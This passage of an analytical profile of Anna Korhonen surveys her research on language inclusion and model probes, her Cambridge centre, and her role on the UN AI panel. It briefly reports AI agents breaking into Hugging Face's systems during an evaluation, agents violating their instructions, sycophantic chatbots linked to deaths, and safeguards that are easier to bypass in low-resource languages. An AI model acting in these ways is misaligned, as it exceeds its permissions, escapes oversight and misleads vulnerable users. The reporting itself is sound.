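This is strong evidence that developers concentrate on a few languages, but weaker evidence about what speakers can use, because a model counts whether or not it works. Occhini and colleagues point out that another English model adds little to what English speakers already have. The gap in usefulness could therefore be growing much more slowly than the gap in the number of models, or even shrinking if a few large multilingual models are improving. The researchers also checked their results against the languages covered by published benchmarks and found a similar concentration.

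They also argue that language AI has spread in a sudden surge, unlike mobile phones or personal computers, which spread slowly at first. But they count all of a language's speakers as covered as soon as it has one open conversational model, whereas the figures for phones and computers are for devices that people bought or own. The surge therefore shows how fast developers added languages to their models, not how fast people took up the technology.

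The most practical result is an index, also called EQUATE, of how ready each language is for AI. It combines 29 features covering existing AI resources, digital infrastructure and social and economic conditions, weighted using a survey of experts. Beyond the languages already well served, more than a thousand have the foundations for language technology, such as web text, dictionaries or grammars. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other language technologies. This list is more useful to a funder with limited money than a ranking by number of speakers.

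A high score means that developers could build something, but Occhini and colleagues stress that it does not mean the speakers want it. *COACT*, by Petti, Claus and colleagues, again including Korhonen and Reichart, gives guidance on finding out what speakers want. They reviewed research on working with communities and drew up a five-stage process, from planning and fieldwork to long-term maintenance, in which local people share in the decisions. They note that most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people, partly because real partnership is slow and expensive. Their roadmap synthesises other people's recommendations, and they searched only in English, which is a limitation in a paper about neglected languages.

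Other members of the lab work on supplying the missing data. MURI, a 2025 project by Abdullatif Köksal, Korhonen and others, takes texts that people wrote in low-resource languages and generates instructions that those texts would answer well. The team produced more than two million training examples in 200 languages this way, without paying anyone to write them. In another 2025 paper, Evgeniia Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen found that standard ways of adapting a large language model to a new language made it better at producing the language, at least superficially, but did not improve its understanding as much.

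### Reading a model's preferences from the inside

Korhonen's group also studies what goes on inside language models. Developers often use one model to judge the output of another, for example by asking which of two summaries is more coherent. The answers can depend on irrelevant details, such as which summary comes first. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), Maiya, Liu, Ramit Debnath and Korhonen tried to get better judgements by reading the model's internal states instead of its answer.

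The researchers show the model two texts followed by a sentence stating that the first is better, and record the model's embedding of that sentence's last word. They then do the same with a sentence stating that the second is better. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes most of what the two prompts share. The researchers also subtract the average for each version, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2". They hope that what remains mainly reflects which statement the model treats as true.

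A probe, which is a simple classifier, then turns this difference d into a probability:

P(first text is better) = σ(w · d)

Here w is a list of weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In the supervised version, the researchers fit the weights to human judgements. In the unsupervised version, they work without human judgements and take the direction in which the differences vary most.

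Maiya and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On six datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probes matched human judgments more closely than the models' own answers did, for every model except the smallest. A small model with a probe nearly always did better than much larger models of the same family that answered the question directly. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still. For the Gemma 2 models, supervised probes also outperformed retraining the model on the same examples, though the researchers expect retraining to work better with enough data.

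The unsupervised probes also transferred well from one task to another. A probe fitted to summaries of news articles scored an F measure of 0.99 at choosing sensible endings for short stories, compared with 0.87 for a supervised probe. Prompts designed to mislead the judge made every method perform worse, but the probes' performance generally fell less than that of direct answers.

Studies of verbs in BERT had left open whether a model uses the information that a probe can find in it. Maiya and colleagues tested this by preventing a model from using the direction that the probe had found. If the model relied on that direction to judge texts, its judgements should have become much worse, but the F measure changed by 0.03 at most. The model seems not to use that information, or at least not to need it.

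The researchers suggest two explanations. Many directions may carry the same information, so blocking one makes no difference. Or the probe may pick up the model's reaction to a statement it has just read, which could differ from how the model forms its own judgement. Either way, the probes are useful for making fairly accurate judgements with little compute, but they are not yet a reliable way to discover a model's beliefs. Their readings can also shift with the wording of the prompt, such as an instruction to act as a professor.

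## Human-centred AI: the Cambridge centres, the UN panel and her stated views

Korhonen directs the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), and Ramit Debnath, who worked with her on the probes, is its executive director. According to the centre's *About Us*, its other leaders include specialists in robotics, interactive systems, psychiatric brain imaging and the psychology of education. Its members also include academics in music, law, macroeconomics and physical geography, as well as Collier, Vulić and Reichart from the language lab.

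CHIA's founding principle is to advance AI for the benefit of humanity. Its members expect AI to help with problems such as poverty, pandemics and natural disasters, but only if it becomes "more human". They mean that researchers should combine machine learning with knowledge from other disciplines about how people think, create and live together.

Google gave CHIA a grant when the centre was new. The University of Cambridge announced the grant alongside a multi-year research agreement with Google, and said the purpose was responsible AI that is inspired by people and benefits them. CHIA also invites other companies and donors to support its work.

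In October 2025 CHIA began teaching an MPhil and a PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. Korhonen co-directs the MPhil, and the centre lists 18 PhD students. The courses cover the technical side of AI and the social, ethical, environmental and industrial settings in which people use it.

ITH, which Korhonen co-founded and co-directs, brings together CHIA and two older Cambridge centres. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk studies threats that could destroy humanity or cripple civilisation. The institute therefore covers the most extreme risks of AI, although Korhonen's own research is on other subjects.

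### The UN panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Korhonen to its new scientific panel on AI. The Assembly had created the panel the previous August through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Korhonen's term runs until 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that follows UN negotiations.

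The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them. He then recommended 40 names to the Assembly. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the vote was 117 in favour and two against, with two abstentions. According to the Inquirer, the United States objected both to the panel and to the UN's selection process, which the US representative called "nontransparent". The representative also said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

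The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Korhonen under Finland and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics under the United Kingdom. In the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *CHIA Director Professor Anna Korhonen Appointed to UN Panel on AI* (2026), Korhonen said on joining that the appointment fitted her research on responsible, human-centred AI and its use for sustainable development.

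The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It must produce a report every year, and it may publish shorter briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts. It cannot set rules, enforce standards or tell governments which policies to adopt, and military AI is outside its remit. The UN provides a secretariat but cannot review or approve the findings.

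This independence sets it apart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments review drafts and approve the summaries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Climate reports take six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI, but the long review makes them harder to dispute. The AI panel works much faster, but its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, yet four members work mainly for large American technology companies. The membership list includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

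The panel has published three documents. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The members presented the report to governments in Geneva a few days later. Their next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

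The first brief, in September, was about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where Korhonen's colleagues had counted models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents when the breach happened that summer. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had coincided in a real system. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

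The second brief, in November, covered how countries can build their ability to use AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that countries need not train the most advanced models themselves and can use existing systems or adapt open models with rented computers and carefully chosen local data. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, so the panel recommends tests developed with native speakers.

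Much of this is close to Korhonen's own research. For example, the July report's estimate of how many languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI matches what Occhini and colleagues found. But this match is not evidence that Korhonen wrote the passage, because the panel credits the report to all its members jointly and several others work on language. Martha Palmer is a computational linguist, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network for African language technology, and Leslie Teo leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia.

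### Her argument for human-centred AI

In April 2024 the technology news site TechCrunch interviewed Korhonen for a series on women in AI. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Women in AI* (2024) reposted the opening, which describes her as studying the intersection of linguistics and AI. Global Village Space's *Anna Korhonen pioneering natural language processing in the AI revolution*, a rewrite of the interview, attributes her interest in AI to the complexity of human intelligence, especially language. The rewrite is not very reliable, because it says she started out in engineering and computer science, but her first degree was in linguistics.

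She set out her views more fully a year later. Korhonen, in *Humans should be at the heart of AI*, an essay that the university published on 3 April 2025, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI could do a great deal of good, for example in climate science, healthcare, education and public services.
2. Current systems do not grasp human behaviour, social dynamics or context well enough. Because they are also limited in communication, reasoning and judgement, they fall short in many critical tasks.
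3. Developers should therefore design AI to support people's abilities instead of replacing them, to reflect people's values, and to serve communities worldwide.
4. Engineers cannot do this alone. They need the social, behavioural, cognitive, clinical and environmental sciences, and the arts.
5. Researchers should work with companies, policymakers, charities and civil society to find out what people need, and should test systems in real settings.
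6. Universities should teach future developers about the social, ethical, environmental and industrial context of their work.

The third step contains most of what she means by human-centred AI, and the last three are ways to achieve it. CHIA and its degrees are an attempt to put them into practice. The essay is partly a case for her own centre, which doesn't invalidate the argument but may explain why she gives universities such a large role.

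There is good evidence for the first step. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The panel reports that this screening, together with follow-up treatment from an existing care network, saved thousands of people from preventable blindness. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results.

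AlphaFold, however, is hard to reconcile with Korhonen's claim that AI can deliver on its promise only if it better understands human intelligence, values and needs. It is valuable to medicine without any such understanding. Even in the Indian screening programme, health workers, not the software, understood what patients needed.

Her claim is more convincing if it is about the people who build and use AI. They need to know whether a patient can get to a clinic, or whether a teacher has time to learn a new tool. CHIA's members also propose making the system itself more human, but that is a separate matter, and a more human manner can even do harm. Some chatbots agree with their users regardless of the facts, and the panel links this to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. "Human-inspired" AI is therefore different from human-centred AI, although the centre treats them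 as parts of one programme.

### Whether the argument depends on AI's weaknesses

What Korhonen wrote about reasoning in April 2025 is now badly out of date. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, according to the panel. The best models also answer about 95 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36 percent in 2023. AI has also improved at practical work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

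These results are weaker evidence on her other complaint, that AI does not grasp people and their circumstances. A mathematics problem has the same answer whoever asks it. Freelance work is a better test because the agent has to work out what a client wants, though it has a written brief to work from. In July the panel still listed reliability, complex projects and performance across languages and cultures among AI's limitations. Korhonen's second step is therefore better supported on context than on reasoning, though neither weakness is certain to last.

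Most of her recommendations would still hold without it. Even if an AI system understood people as well as an experienced social worker does, someone would have to decide whether a council should use the system to help its social workers or to replace them. That choice hardly arises while AI is bad at the job, so this part of her argument becomes more urgent as AI improves.

While AI systems are weak, employers have a practical reason to keep people. Once the systems are good, anyone who wants to keep people needs another reason, such as the value of the work to those who do it or the need for someone to be accountable. Korhonen states that AI should enhance people's abilities rather than replace them, but she does not argue for this view. A patient with no access to a doctor might well prefer an AI doctor to AI that only supports doctors.

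She says that progress depends on the choices people make, and employment data offer some evidence for this. The panel cites research which found that in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The two findings concern different groups of workers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

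The recommendation to draw on many disciplines depends more on AI's weaknesses. If developers need psychologists and linguists because models have too little information about people, they will need these experts less as models learn more from data. This has already happened in Korhonen's field, where neural models made much of her hand analysis of verbs unnecessary.

But besides supplying a model with facts, specialists decide what is worth building and judge whether it works. A psychologist can check whether a tutoring program helps children learn or merely gets their homework done, and a model's knowledge of psychology would not replace that check. This is a good reason to involve other disciplines, and a stronger one than Korhonen gives.

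Her call for testing in real settings applies even if AI systems are highly capable. The panel gives the example of healthcare, where AI saves time on paperwork, but people also consult the same systems about their symptoms, and mistakes there can be far more serious. As the panel puts it, "Capability does not equal appropriateness." A system's high score on a medical exam would not settle whether a clinic should use it, because patients may describe their symptoms badly or misunderstand the advice.

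Korhonen put the point differently in July 2026, when she told CHIA that the questions that will shape AI's future are "fundamentally human" and that no single discipline can answer them alone. This position is easier to defend than the essay's second step because it does not depend on a claim about what AI cannot do. But she was commenting on her election to the British Academy, so it would be wrong to treat the remark as a considered revision of the essay.

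### What "human-centred" rules out

A more serious problem is that the term may be too broad to exclude much. Hardly anyone sets out to build AI that ignores people's needs, and almost any product supports somebody. Andrei Neznamov, another member of the UN panel, is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a large Russian bank. His work there may well fit what Korhonen wants, but we can't tell from his title alone. CHIA's membership doesn't help define the term either, since it covers so much of the university.

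Human-centred AI is meant to support people instead of replacing them, but it is often unclear which people count. A program that translates medical leaflets into Igbo might replace a translator and help thousands of patients. CRAB, the tool that Korhonen's team built to sort cancer research, took over some of risk assessors' work so that they could spend more time on judgement. Most people would probably call both tools human-centred, though both replace some human work. Korhonen also wants AI to reflect "our values" and serve diverse communities, but she does not explain how developers should choose when those communities' values conflict.

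The best reply is that human-centred AI is mainly a way of working, and that a developer can clearly fail to follow it. A company fails if it tests a product only on benchmarks, tests it only in English before selling it worldwide, or never asks the intended users what they need. The guidance Korhonen wrote with Petti, Claus and other colleagues on sharing decisions with language communities is much more specific than her essay.

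There is also some evidence from education that the approach makes a difference. The panel reports gains from human-centred AI tools designed around teaching, when teachers were well prepared to use them. When AI replaces mental effort instead of supporting it, it can undermine critical thinking. A school could use the same model in either way, so the difference lies in how the model is used and would not show up in its specifications.

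This reply works better for research projects than for policy. A funder can ask applicants how they will involve users and where they will test a system. A regulator deciding whether a product is human-centred would need definite standards, such as how many errors are acceptable and who must be able to overrule the system. The essay doesn't provide such standards, and could hardly be expected to at that length, but without them a company can easily adopt the label.

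### Safety, regulation and catastrophic risk

Korhonen mentions safety once in the essay, in a list of growing concerns that also includes bias, misinformation and job losses. She wants AI to be trustworthy, and she wants developers to test it in the real world with partners that include policymakers. Her proposals are for researchers and universities, and she does not argue for or against new laws. She also does not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The essay is about how to make AI useful to people, so these omissions do not show what she thinks about either subject.

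The UN panel went much further in its July report, warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. As a member, Korhonen shares responsibility for the report, but under its disclaimer members agree broadly with the findings and need not endorse every point. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, made stronger statements when they launched the report. In the panel's press release, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species were too high (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The release does not attribute the co-chairs' statements to Korhonen or the other members.
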